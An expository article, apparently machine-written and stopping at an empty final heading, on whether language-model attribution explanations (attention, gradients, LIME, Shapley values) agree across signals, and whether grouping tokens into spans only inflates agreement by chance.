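# Do explanations of language models change when attention is swapped for gradients, and do spans change less than tokens?

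## Token scores, signals and spans

An attribution explanation scores each piece of a text by how much it mattered for one output of a language model. Readers see these scores as highlighted words. Researchers can compute them by reading off the model's attention weights, taking gradients of its output, or deleting words and recording how the output changes. These methods often produce different highlights for the same model and text.

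Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, discuss the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking". A model for natural language inference has to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and the right label here is contradiction. Suppose, for illustration, that the highest attention weights fall on "Two" and "are" in both sentences, while the largest gradients fall on "women", "running", "men" and "walking". The two explanations share no words, but they match when compared by phrase, because each has one word in "Two women", "are running", "Two men" and "are walking". Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since four words drawn at random from these eight would touch a little over three of the four phrases on average.

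Explanations of a trained model show a similar pattern. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compares six methods, none based on attention, on a 13-token example about shipyard workers. No two methods selected the same four tokens, and together they selected 12 of the 13. Yet the vast majority selected at least one word from each of the phrases "are standing" and "are unloading".

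### From one output to a score for each token

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. The model that Kamp and colleagues used splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading". An attribution explains a single number. For a classifier, that number is usually the logit of one class, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. For a model that writes text, it can be the log-probability of one generated token, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the established gradient methods all explain a single number of this sort. Explaining a longer answer requires a sum, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the generated tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The choice of number affects the attribution, because a word that counts in favour of "contradiction" may count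 against "entailment".

An attribution for a chosen output f is a list of scores (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each of the n input tokens, where aᵢ estimates how important token i was for f. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives this definition and sorts the ways of obtaining the scores into families. The signal is the quantity that the scores come from. The table gives one formula for each common signal, where eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the vector that represents the token inside the model, and ∇ᵢf is the gradient of f with respect to eᵢ.

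| Signal | Score of token i | Can the score be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) | No |
| Plain gradient | ‖∇ᵢf‖ | No (yes, if one takes the mean of the components instead of a norm) |
| Gradient times input | eᵢ · ∇ᵢf | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(e′ + t(e − e′)) dt | Yes |
| Attention weighted by its gradient | αᵢ · ∂f/∂αᵢ | Yes |
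| Deletion | f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except i) | Yes |
| Shapley value | average, over all orderings of the tokens, of f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P), where P holds the tokens ahead of i | Yes |

A model computes attention weights whenever it processes an input. Each attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each token, turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from the tokens. In BERT-style classifiers, the relevant query belongs to a special marker at the start of the input, whose final representation is used for classification. Real models have many heads and usually many layers, so attention can give several different scores for the same token. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, take either the average or the maximum over the heads of a one-layer model and note that the two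 can give very different explanations. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, use only the most important head of the last layer. Attention rollout combines attention from all layers. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, rollout averages each layer's attention matrix over its heads, averages the result with the identity matrix (to allow for the part of each token's vector that bypasses attention), and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

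A gradient measures how fast the output would change under a tiny change to a token's embedding. The embedding is a vector, so the gradient is too, and researchers reduce it to one score by taking the mean of its components, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) or its length (the L2 norm). Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which adds a direction and therefore a sign. Both methods can miss a token that matters a great deal if the output is locally flat, because the gradient there is near zero. Integrated Gradients addresses this by accumulating the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input e′, often all zeros, to the actual input. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), implementations typically approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

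The weighted form of attention multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. A token with a large weight therefore gets a small score if the output barely changes when that weight changes.

Deletion requires only the model's outputs with and without the token, not access to its internals. In practice, a mask symbol usually replaces the deleted token. Removing one token at a time misses cases where tokens work together or substitute for one another. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by averaging the effect of adding token i over every order in which the tokens can be added. Calculating them exactly requires 2ⁿ evaluations of the model, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features, so Sun and colleagues approximate them with Kernel SHAP. LIME, another deletion method, removes random sets of words,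 fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs and uses its coefficients as scores, which can also be negative.

In a toy example, two "tokens" are each a single number, the output is their product, f = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The plain gradient and gradient times input are both (1, 1). Deleting either token by setting it to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so deletion also gives (1, 1). Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give (½, ½), as Sarpong and Commey work out. Only these last two methods give scores that sum to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline, which is 1 here. This property is called completeness.

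The meaning of a highlighted token depends on whether its score is positive or negative. In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, all the methods give high importance to the word "questionable", but only LIME and gradient times input mark its contribution as negative. Attention, whether averaged or maximised over heads, ranks "popular" first, and none of the other methods do. Signs also complicate top-k selection, which usually shows only the k highest-scoring tokens. A token with a strong negative score ranks at the bottom by signed score but near the top by absolute value, so two researchers can get different highlights from the same scores. This problem doesn't arise with attention weights and gradient norms, because they carry no sign.

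### Drawing the borders of a span

A span is a run of neighbouring tokens treated as one unit. One reason to use spans is that single words can mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows a negative film review containing the words "very little positive". The method Grad-ELLM highlights the whole phrase, while the other methods tend to highlight "positive" or tokens near it. A reader who saw only "positive" would misunderstand why the model called the review negative.

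It is less obvious where a span should begin and end. Ray Choudhury and colleagues require it to be "sufficient to bear meaning", which allows spans at more than one level. In the earlier example, "Two women" is a high-level span and "women" is a low-level span inside it. Their annotators saw a parse tree but did not have to follow it. On SNLI, a standard dataset of premises and hypotheses, all three annotators marked exactly the same pair of high-level spans in 3,225 cases. The count rises to 5,617 if the spans need to share only one token on each side. People who broadly agree on which phrases matter often place the boundaries a word or two apart.

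Automatic methods set span borders by rule, and a parser's rules come from grammar. Kamp and colleagues used a shallow parser called a chunker, which cuts a sentence into short phrases that do not overlap, and they treated each punctuation mark as its own span. Their average input of 24.4 tokens becomes 15.3 spans, or about 1.6 tokens per span, so many spans are single words and only slightly larger than tokens. A sentence splitter makes much larger units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) assigns every token to the sentence that contains it and then scores the influence of one sentence on another. A fixed window is cruder because it cuts the text after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a phrase. Parsers, splitters and windows all set borders from the text alone, so the borders do not change when the signal does.

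Clustering the scores themselves gives up that independence. Sun and colleagues start with scores for pairs of tokens, one from each part of the input, such as a claim and its evidence. They build a network in which tokens are nodes and the pair scores are the strengths of the links. The Louvain algorithm then groups tokens that have strong links to one another and weak links to the rest. Neighbouring tokens from the same group form a span in each part, and the two spans make up a span interaction, which has one joint score. If a researcher replaces attention with Shapley values, the span borders change along with the scores. Any difference between the two explanations therefore mixes a change in the spans with a change in their importance.

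### From token scores to span scores

Once the span borders are fixed, a grouping rule turns the token scores into a result for each span. The usual rules are to take the sum, mean or maximum of the token scores, or to count a span as chosen when any of its tokens is among the k highest-scoring. The example below applies these rules to the sentence "Two young women are running outside", with made-up token scores that add up to 1.

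| Span | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Chosen, with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two young women | 0.14, 0.18, 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.18 | no |
| are running | 0.03, 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.29 | yes |
| outside | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | yes |

The sum ranks "Two young women" first, the mean ranks "outside" first, and the maximum ranks "are running" first. Selecting every phrase that contains a chosen token leaves out "Two young women", even though it ranks first under the sum. With k = 3, the next token, "young", would add that phrase, and the explanation would then mark the entire sentence.

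Length accounts for much of this. A sum grows with the number of tokens, while a mean dilutes one important word among unimportant neighbours. XRAI, an image method that Sarpong and Commey describe, uses a mean to correct for size, dividing the summed score of an image region by the region's area. But a sum preserves completeness, since the span totals still add up to the difference from the baseline. With signed scores, positive and negative values can cancel in both the sum and the mean. Two tokens at +0.3 and −0.3 give a span score of zero, the same as a span the model did not use.

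Sun and colleagues describe their span-interaction score as an average over token pairs, but their printed formula divides the sum of the pair scores by the number of tokens in the two spans. For two spans of three tokens each, it divides the sum of nine pair scores by six. Unlike a true average, the formula therefore favours long spans.

Kamp and colleagues doubt that combining scores makes sense. If one method tends to favour the determiner in a noun phrase and another the noun, a sum or mean will reflect those tendencies, so the researchers record only whether a method selected any part of the phrase. Deletion needs no grouping rule, because one can remove a whole sentence and measure the effect directly. That effect need not equal any combination of the single-token scores. In the toy product above, deleting both tokens together changes the output by 1, while the changes from deleting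 each one separately add up to 2.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability across signals means that an explanation, or its measured quality, changes little when only the signal changes. The model, the input, the output to be explained and the amount of text shown must stay the same. For spans, the borders and the grouping rule must also stay the same. The change can be measured in several ways, including correlations between score lists and overlaps between selections.

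Researchers also use the word stability to mean robustness to small changes in the input. The strict form requires a constant L such that ‖a(x) − a(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two inputs x and y, where a(x) is the attribution for x. Raw gradients fail this requirement in practice, so some methods average them over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Retraining the same architecture from a different random starting point also yields different attributions, and stability can refer to how little they differ. Kamp and colleagues trained their model ten times and analysed the one whose attributions varied least, which limits this source of variation in their comparison of methods but does not measure it. An attribution could be stable in either sense and still differ greatly from the attribution from another signal.

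None of this shows whether an explanation is good. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people would mark as important. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone do what they set out to do, such as deciding when to trust a prediction. Chen and colleagues argue for keeping faithfulness and plausibility separate, because an explanation can highlight sensible words that had no causal effect on the prediction. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a model labels a pair of sentences a contradiction merely because the hypothesis contains "not", a faithful explanation marks "not", even if that looks odd to someone who has read both sentences.

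Stability across signals guarantees neither property, since two signals can agree on the wrong words. Kamp and colleagues do see agreement as some evidence. They argue that methods that work in different ways are more likely to be right if they select the same tokens, just as a scientific result is more credible when different experiments confirm it. But they warn that some methods correlate by design. For instance, gradient times input is a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so agreement between those two is much weaker evidence about the model than agreement between either of them and deletion.

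## How stability across signals is measured

Swapping one signal for another can change which words an explanation marks and how well it scores on a test of quality. A large change in one can come with little or no change in the other. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and a review contains both. If one signal marks "superb" and another marks "brilliant", the explanations share no words, but any test that treats the two words alike will give them the same score. Conversely, two explanations may share three of their four words but score very differently because only one includes the "not" that decided the prediction.

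### Spread in measured quality

Spread measures the change in quality. Let Q(s) be the average quality score of explanations built from signal s, with everything else held fixed. Then

spread = max Q(s) − min Q(s),

taken over all the signals in the comparison.

One possible score is the share of tokens that must be removed, starting with the most important, before the model changes its prediction; lower is better. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports this score for four methods. For a BERT classifier of sentences from film reviews, it ranged from 22% with SHAP to 50% with plain gradients, a spread of 28 percentage points. On financial headlines it ranged from 60% to 68%, a spread of 8 points. Removing tokens in random order took 61% on the film sentences and 72% on the headlines, so the methods gave similar results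 on the headlines partly because none of them did much better than random.

Spread also grows with the number of signals and with noise. If three signals were equally good, but each score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the average spread would still be about 1.7 points. A fair comparison of tokens with spans therefore uses the same signals for both and enough inputs to make the errors small.

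### Comparing rankings and selections

Scores from different explanation methods are hard to compare directly because they come in different units. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods, 24 of whom said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME, for instance, gives coefficients of a linear model, while Shapley values divide up a total. Most measures therefore ignore the size of the scores and compare only their order or the top-k selection.

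Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. If dᵢ is the difference between token i's ranks under the two signals, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for random ones. Its weakness is that it also counts tokens ranked too low to be highlighted. If two signals rank a 24-token input identically, except that the tokens in places 1 to 4 swap with those in places 5 to 8, the correlation is 0.94 even though the two top-4 selections share no tokens. If the signals instead agree on the top four tokens and their order but rank the other 20 at random, the correlation averages only 0.42. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of attention heads rather than tokens, reports both rank correlation and top-k overlap, along with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of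 the list.

Jaccard overlap compares only the selections. If A and B are the sets of tokens or spans that two signals select, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of units in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Krishna and colleagues use a close relative called feature agreement, |A ∩ B| / k, which divides by the size of one selection.

A third measure, agreement@k, works for any number of methods. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, define the relevance r(w) of a token w as the fraction of methods that select it. Agreement@k is then the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selects:

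agreement@k = Σ r(w) / (number of tokens with r(w) > 0).

With two methods, a token in both selections has relevance 1 and a token in only one has relevance ½. So

agreement@k = (|A ∩ B| + ½(|A ∪ B| − |A ∩ B|)) / |A ∪ B| = (1 + J)/2.

The score is 0.5 when the two selections share nothing. A score of 0.6 means a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2, though it could be mistaken for moderate agreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint about models of DNA sequences, warn against treating 0.5 as a natural midpoint for agreement between methods. The minimum score falls from 0.5 with two methods to 1/6 with six, so a score for six methods together is not comparable with an average over pairs.

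### How much agreement chance produces

The sentence "the workers are unloading big crates this morning" has eight tokens in four phrases of two tokens each. Suppose one signal selects "workers" and "unloading", and another selects "the" and "are". The token Jaccard is 0 because the selections share no tokens. If a phrase counts as selected when any of its tokens is selected, both signals select "the workers" and "are unloading", and the phrase Jaccard is 1.

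Grouping seems to have turned total disagreement into total agreement. To see how much of this chance could produce, suppose that both signals pick two tokens at random. Whatever the first pick, the second is equally likely to be any of the 28 possible pairs. One of these is the same pair (Jaccard 1), 12 share one token with it (Jaccard ⅓), and 15 share none. The expected token Jaccard is

(1 × 1 + 12 × ⅓ + 15 × 0) / 28 = 5/28 ≈ 0.18.

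For phrases, one also has to allow for picks that fall inside a single phrase, as 4 of the 28 pairs do. A pick therefore touches one phrase with probability 1/7 and two phrases with probability 6/7. If both picks touch two phrases, which has probability 36/49, they touch the same two with probability 1/6 and have exactly one in common with probability 4/6. The expected Jaccard is then 1/6 + (4/6 × ⅓) = 7/18. In all other cases, with total probability 13/49, it is ¼. Together this gives

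(36/49 × 7/18) + (13/49 × ¼) = 69/196 ≈ 0.35.

If average Jaccard rose from 0.18 on tokens to 0.35 on phrases in a study, we could therefore conclude nothing about the signals, because random picks would produce the same rise. Even the perfect phrase match in the example is weak evidence on its own, because about one in eight pairs of random picks touches exactly the same phrases.

The usual remedy is to rescale the score. If s is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

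corrected agreement = (s − c) / (1 − c).

The corrected score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at the chance level and negative below it. A phrase Jaccard of 0.35 becomes 0, and the token Jaccard of 0 becomes −0.22. For two methods, Jaccard and agreement@k give the same corrected score, because the correction removes the extra ½. The formula comes from older work on comparing sets. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, applies it to the number of variables two selections share, which averages k²/n when each selection picks k of n variables at random. She shows that plain Jaccard rises with k even for random selections, while the corrected index stays near zero.

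### The effects of k, input length and span length

Kamp and colleagues find that agreement on tokens generally rises as k approaches the number of tokens in the sentence, which would happen by chance alone. For two random selections of k tokens from a 24-token input, the expected Jaccard is 0.10 with k = 4, 0.21 with k = 8 and 0.34 with k = 12. With k fixed at 4, the expected value is 0.22 for an input of 12 tokens but 0.05 for one of 48, so short inputs look more stable than long ones.

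Agreement scores also depend on the measure. Krishna and colleagues explained a model trained on data about criminal defendants, with seven input features, and compared the top five features from each explanation method. Two random selections of five features would share 5/7 of them on average, a feature agreement of 0.71. Pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order, averages 0.5 for random rankings. Rank agreement, which requires the same feature in the same position, averages 1/7, or 0.14. The study found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for its other measures, and random rankings would show the same pattern.

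Longer spans raise the chance level further. The table shows this for two signals that each pick four random tokens from a 24-token input. A span counts as chosen if it contains any of those tokens.

| Unit | Units in the input | Average number chosen | Chance Jaccard | Chance agreement@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 24 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Two-token span | 12 | 3.7 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
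| Four-token span | 6 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Eight-token span | 3 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Selecting a fixed percentage of units, rather than every unit touched by a chosen token, keeps the average chance level steadier, but random selections still often share nothing when a text has few units. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) select the top 25% of tokens or of sentences. In a text of eight sentences, that is two sentences, so the Jaccard can only be 0, ⅓ or 1. They compared explanations of a trained classifier before and after randomising its final layers, where little overlap is a good sign. On film reviews, the sentence selections shared nothing in 49% of cases and the token selections in only 8%, which they count in favour of sentences. But two random selections of two sentences out of eight share nothing 54% of the time, whereas random quarters of a long list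 of tokens nearly always share something.

### Choosing the right baseline

A chance baseline has to select as many units as the methods do. In their study of phrases, Kamp and colleagues first estimated chance for k = 4, when a method selects about 16% of the tokens and touches about 23% of the phrases. They shuffled lists with those proportions and got an agreement@k of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. This fits a formula proved in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*: if each of two methods selects every unit independently with probability p, the expected Jaccard is p/(2 − p). (On very short inputs an exact count is better. The formula gives 0.14 for the eight-token example, not 0.18.)

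Kamp and colleagues also let k vary with the shape of the scores, which makes some methods select far more tokens. Integrated Gradients, for instance, selected tokens in 6.9 phrases on average instead of 3.7. A second baseline accounts for this by shuffling each method's scores and applying the same rule. It gave an agreement of 0.56 to 0.60 for tokens and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases. After correction, the study's average phrase agreement of 0.69 becomes 0.28 with the first baseline but only about 0.09 with the average of the second.

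The baseline should also go through the same grouping step. In the eight-token example, drawing two tokens at random and then grouping them gives an expected Jaccard of 0.35, while drawing two phrases at random gives 0.39. The difference can be larger when phrases vary in length, since random tokens land in long phrases more often. Two random tokens out of eight touch a given one-token phrase 25% of the time and a given four-token phrase 79% of the time. Rank correlation also needs a baseline that goes through the grouping step, because long spans tend to get high sums from any signal without negative scores. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart scans, argues generally for measuring chance by scoring a random map through the same pipeline.

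Even a matched random baseline can be too low if the signals share a bias unrelated to the input. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained classifiers to detect whether a ten-word sentence contained the name "John". When the name was absent, no word in the sentence identified its class. Yet explanations from models trained with different random seeds still correlated at about 0.7 with the average explanation. The researchers suggest the models did not treat all words as equally irrelevant, since words near the beginning and end tended to score higher. They studied only one attribution method, but two signals that both favour the first and last words would overlap for the same reason. One could test for this by comparing the first signal's explanation of one input with the second signal's explanation of a different input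 of the same length. Han and Kim made a similar adjustment for DNA motifs, which tend to lie near the centre of the input. For one protein, the adjustment raised the chance level from 0.04 to 0.07.

Subtracting the chance level does not show that a result is statistically significant. Two random selections of four tokens out of 24 share at least two tokens about 11% of the time, so an overlap of two on a single input is weak evidence that the signals agree. *Rewired or Gated?* calculates this kind of probability exactly for overlaps between sets of attention heads.

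### An upper reference point

Perfect agreement between signals is rarely a reasonable expectation, because even a single signal can select different tokens when it is recomputed. Zafar, Donini and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. They compared the top 25% of tokens for inputs on which both models made the same prediction. The average Jaccard overlap across 16 combinations of model and dataset was 0.68 for plain gradients, 0.65 for SHAP and 0.56 for Integrated Gradients. Suppose two different signals have an overlap of 0.40, where chance gives 0.15 and recomputing one signal gives 0.65. Their overlap is then halfway between chance and the highest value one could reasonably expect.

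A new seed also produces a new model, which may really use different words. *More Than Words* keeps the model fixed and runs SHAP ten times on the same input, so that only SHAP's random sampling varies. When SHAP was applied directly to whole sentences, the typical overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens in all 12 combinations of trained model and dataset. When sentence scores were sums of token scores, sentences often varied more than tokens. The upper reference therefore depends on both the unit and the grouping rule, so it needs to be measured separately for each.

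How stability is measured also depends on the signal. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares explanations across ten BERT models pretrained from different random weights, separately for each method. For Integrated Gradients, stability can also be tested by changing the baseline input. In the earlier toy example, f = x₁x₂, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, ½) changes the scores from (½, ½) to (¾, ¼), which turns a tie into a clear ranking even though the model and the input stay the same.

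A few training runs may not be enough to show how much attribution scores vary. Han and Kim measured how well an attribution method recovered a known DNA motif. For one protein, three training runs gave scores within 0.01 of one another, but two more runs scored lower by about 0.17 or more.

### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

Two signals can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose a review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "film", and the model's output is

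f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Either word of praise is enough to bring the first term to its maximum. The gradient is therefore zero for both words of praise and 0.1 for "film". Deleting one word at a time gives exactly the same scores. Both signals rank "film" first, and their agreement is perfect. But deleting "superb" and "brilliant" together lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1, while deleting "film" lowers it by only 0.1. Shapley values would reveal this, since they give the three words ½, ½ and 0.1. Zafar, Donini and colleagues mention this kind of redundancy in text as a possible reason why explanations are fragile.

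Kamp and colleagues argue that agreement between different methods makes both more credible, but this holds only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent. If two methods each find the most important of 24 tokens 60% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 23 tokens, a token they agree on is correct 98% of the time. If both always pick the final full stop when they are wrong, the figure drops to 69%. If they are also wrong on the same inputs, it drops to 60%, the same as for one method alone. The full stop is a realistic example because punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top-4 selections of three gradient-based methods in Kamp and colleagues' phrase study.

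For plain gradients, the average overlap between two trained classifiers was 0.68. Zafar, Donini and colleagues found almost the same overlap, 0.69, between a trained classifier and the same classifier with random final layers. For SHAP, the overlap fell from 0.65 in the first comparison to 0.29 in the second. The rest of the network was intact and may have kept some knowledge of the task, but the random layers no longer connected it properly to the labels. High agreement on plain gradients may therefore be weak evidence of how a model reached its prediction.

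The heart-scan study shows that overlap can be a poor measure of what a model uses. Its two models' attributions differed by only 18% in their overlap with the heart's ventricle, yet the ventricle accounted for three times as much of one model's prediction as of the other's. Agreement is even harder to interpret when developers optimise for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, makes consensus between explanation methods part of a model's training objective.

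Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Sarpong and Commey point out that attribution methods define importance relative to different choices, such as what it means for a word to be absent. Testing whether either answer is faithful requires evidence from the model itself, such as how its output changes when the marked words are deleted.

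## What mathematics predicts about signals and grouping

Some disagreements between signals follow from their formulas alone. In a model small enough to write out in full, a token's attention weight, gradient and LIME score are different combinations of the same few quantities. Similar algebra shows when averaging over a phrase brings two signals closer together and when it pushes them apart.

### Three scores from one attention layer

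Lopardo and colleagues analyse a sentiment classifier with a single attention layer. Each token t has an embedding eₜ that combines the word with its position. An attention head multiplies the embedding by learned matrices to get a key, kₜ = W_k eₜ, and a value, vₜ = W_v eₜ. As before, the start marker's query, q, and the keys determine the attention weights αₜ. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and a final row of learned weights, w, turns the average into a number:

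f = w · Σₜ αₜvₜ = Σₜ αₜcₜ, where cₜ = w · vₜ.

Here cₜ is the output the head would give if all its attention fell on token t, so f is a weighted average of these values. With several heads, the classifier averages their outputs and classifies the review as positive if the result is positive. The model has no further nonlinear layers and no skip connections, which carry a token's vector around the attention step in a full transformer.

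For one head, the gradient with respect to a token's embedding is

∇ₜf = αₜ [W_vᵀw + ((cₜ − f)/√d) W_kᵀq],

where d is the length of the key vectors. A small change to the embedding alters the token's value, which gives the first term. It also alters the token's key and so the attention the token receives, which gives the second. Extra attention to a token raises the output only if cₜ is above the average, f. If cₜ is close to f for every token, the second term drops out and every token has the same gradient vector multiplied by its own αₜ. The gradient norm then ranks the tokens exactly as attention does. Some correlation between attention and gradients is therefore built into this model, though Lopardo and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to deeper ones.

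Gradient times input follows by taking the dot product with eₜ:

αₜ [cₜ + (cₜ − f)mₜ], where mₜ = q·kₜ/√d

is the match between query and key before the softmax turns it into a weight.

When LIME removes words here, an "unknown" symbol takes their place. Lopardo and colleagues show that LIME's score for token t is approximately

(3/2)(αₜcₜ − αₕcₕ),

where h stands for the unknown symbol in the same position. Their proof assumes many random samples, words that are all different, and a long text that still fills only a small part of the model's maximum input length. It also needs bounds on the value vectors and on the query-key matches. The assumption about repeated words may matter little in practice. On a review of 99 tokens with only 71 distinct words, the LIME software gave scores close to the formula's.

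The table applies these formulas to an invented three-word review, "dull but charming". The query-key matches are 1.10, 1.79 and 0, and the unknown symbol has cₕ = 0. The LIME formula is meant for much longer texts, so its row only illustrates the form of the score. The last row shows the effect of removing a word completely, so that the softmax redistributes its attention.

| | dull | but | charming |
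|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, αₜ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Output with all attention on this word, cₜ | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | −1.09 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| LIME formula | −0.90 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Complete removal | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The output is −0.5, a negative review. Attention ranks "but" first, while LIME scores it zero. Lopardo and colleagues count this kind of result in LIME's favour, because the final layer cancels whatever the head takes from the word. Yet deleting "but" changes the output more than deleting either of the other words. Its share of the attention passes to "dull" and "charming", and the output falls from −0.5 to −1.25. In this example, "but" matters only because it draws attention away from its neighbours. Masking it with a symbol that drew the same attention would hide that effect, so choosing between deleting and masking a word can change the ranking as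 much as switching from attention to gradients.

### What attention weights leave out

The attention weights don't include the cₜ values, so they reflect neither the sign of a token's effect nor the size of its value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20, which contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution from a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. The paper also finds that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors than tokens with high attention.

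*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes scoring a token by the length of its weighted value vector rather than by the weight alone. This score accounts for the vector's size but not its direction, so a token can score high even if its vector is perpendicular to w and adds nothing to the output. The score also doesn't distinguish tokens that pushed the output up from those that pushed it down.

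Because attention weights have no sign, two related explanations can look opposed. Lopardo and colleagues trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME scores with the average attention in its first layer. On one negative review, the correlation was −0.42, but it became 0.67 when they took absolute values. One review is little evidence about deep models in general, but it shows how much a correlation can depend on whether the researcher keeps the signs.

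Averaging over heads loses more information. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on token A and 0.1 on token B, but the final layer ignores that head. A second head determines the whole output and puts 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. The average attention is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, although the only head that affects the output gives more weight to B.

One could also change the keys of the ignored head, which would change the average attention but not the model's output for any input. Gradients with respect to the input, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values would not change, because they depend only on the function the model computes. Sarpong and Commey call this property implementation invariance. Lopardo and colleagues cite work on a bracket-matching task in which a layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while the model stayed highly accurate. Attention can still show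 how a particular network processes an input, which is different from how its output depends on that input.

In deeper networks, each layer mixes information between positions, so by the last layer the vector at a word's position may hold more information about other words than about that word. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes two related methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing influence back through these mixtures.

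A two-token example shows why the tracing matters. Suppose the first layer builds the vector at position 2 from 80% of token 1 and 20% of token 2, while position 1 keeps only token 1. The last layer then puts weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the two positions. Based on those weights alone, token 2 seems to matter most. Tracing the mixture through both layers gives token 1 a share of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. But if half of each vector bypasses the first layer's attention, as rollout assumes, token 1's share falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 and token 2 again ranks first. The ranking depends on how much of each vector is assumed to bypass attention, and the calculation leaves out value vectors and signs.

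### Where gradients miss a large effect

Gradients take the value vectors into account, but they measure only how the output changes very close to the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The output falls by 0.993 when the input drops to the baseline, but the gradient at the input is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to the input.

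Flatness changes the ranking only when it affects some tokens more than others. If a classifier converts a logit into a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the probability is about a hundredth of the gradient of the logit for every token, so the order stays the same. The order can change if the example has a second token, with f = (1 − e^(−5x₁)) + 0.5x₂ and both inputs equal to 1. The gradients are 0.034 for the first token and 0.5 for the second, but deleting each token separately lowers f by 0.993 and 0.5, so the two methods rank the tokens in opposite orders.

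The ways of turning a gradient into a score also measure different things. *Jacobian Scopes* shows that the gradient norm is proportional to the largest change in the output that a tiny movement of fixed length in any direction could cause. Gradient times input instead estimates the effect of moving the token's embedding to zero, assuming the output changes linearly. A token can therefore have a large gradient norm but a gradient-times-input score near zero, if the output is sensitive to movement in other directions but not towards zero.

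In some networks, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline always give identical scores. This happens when the network has only linear layers and ReLU units (which pass positive numbers and set negative ones to zero) and no constant terms, because its gradient is then the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input. Transformers lack this property because of their softmax and normalisation steps, so the two methods can give different scores.

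### What the impossibility theorem proves

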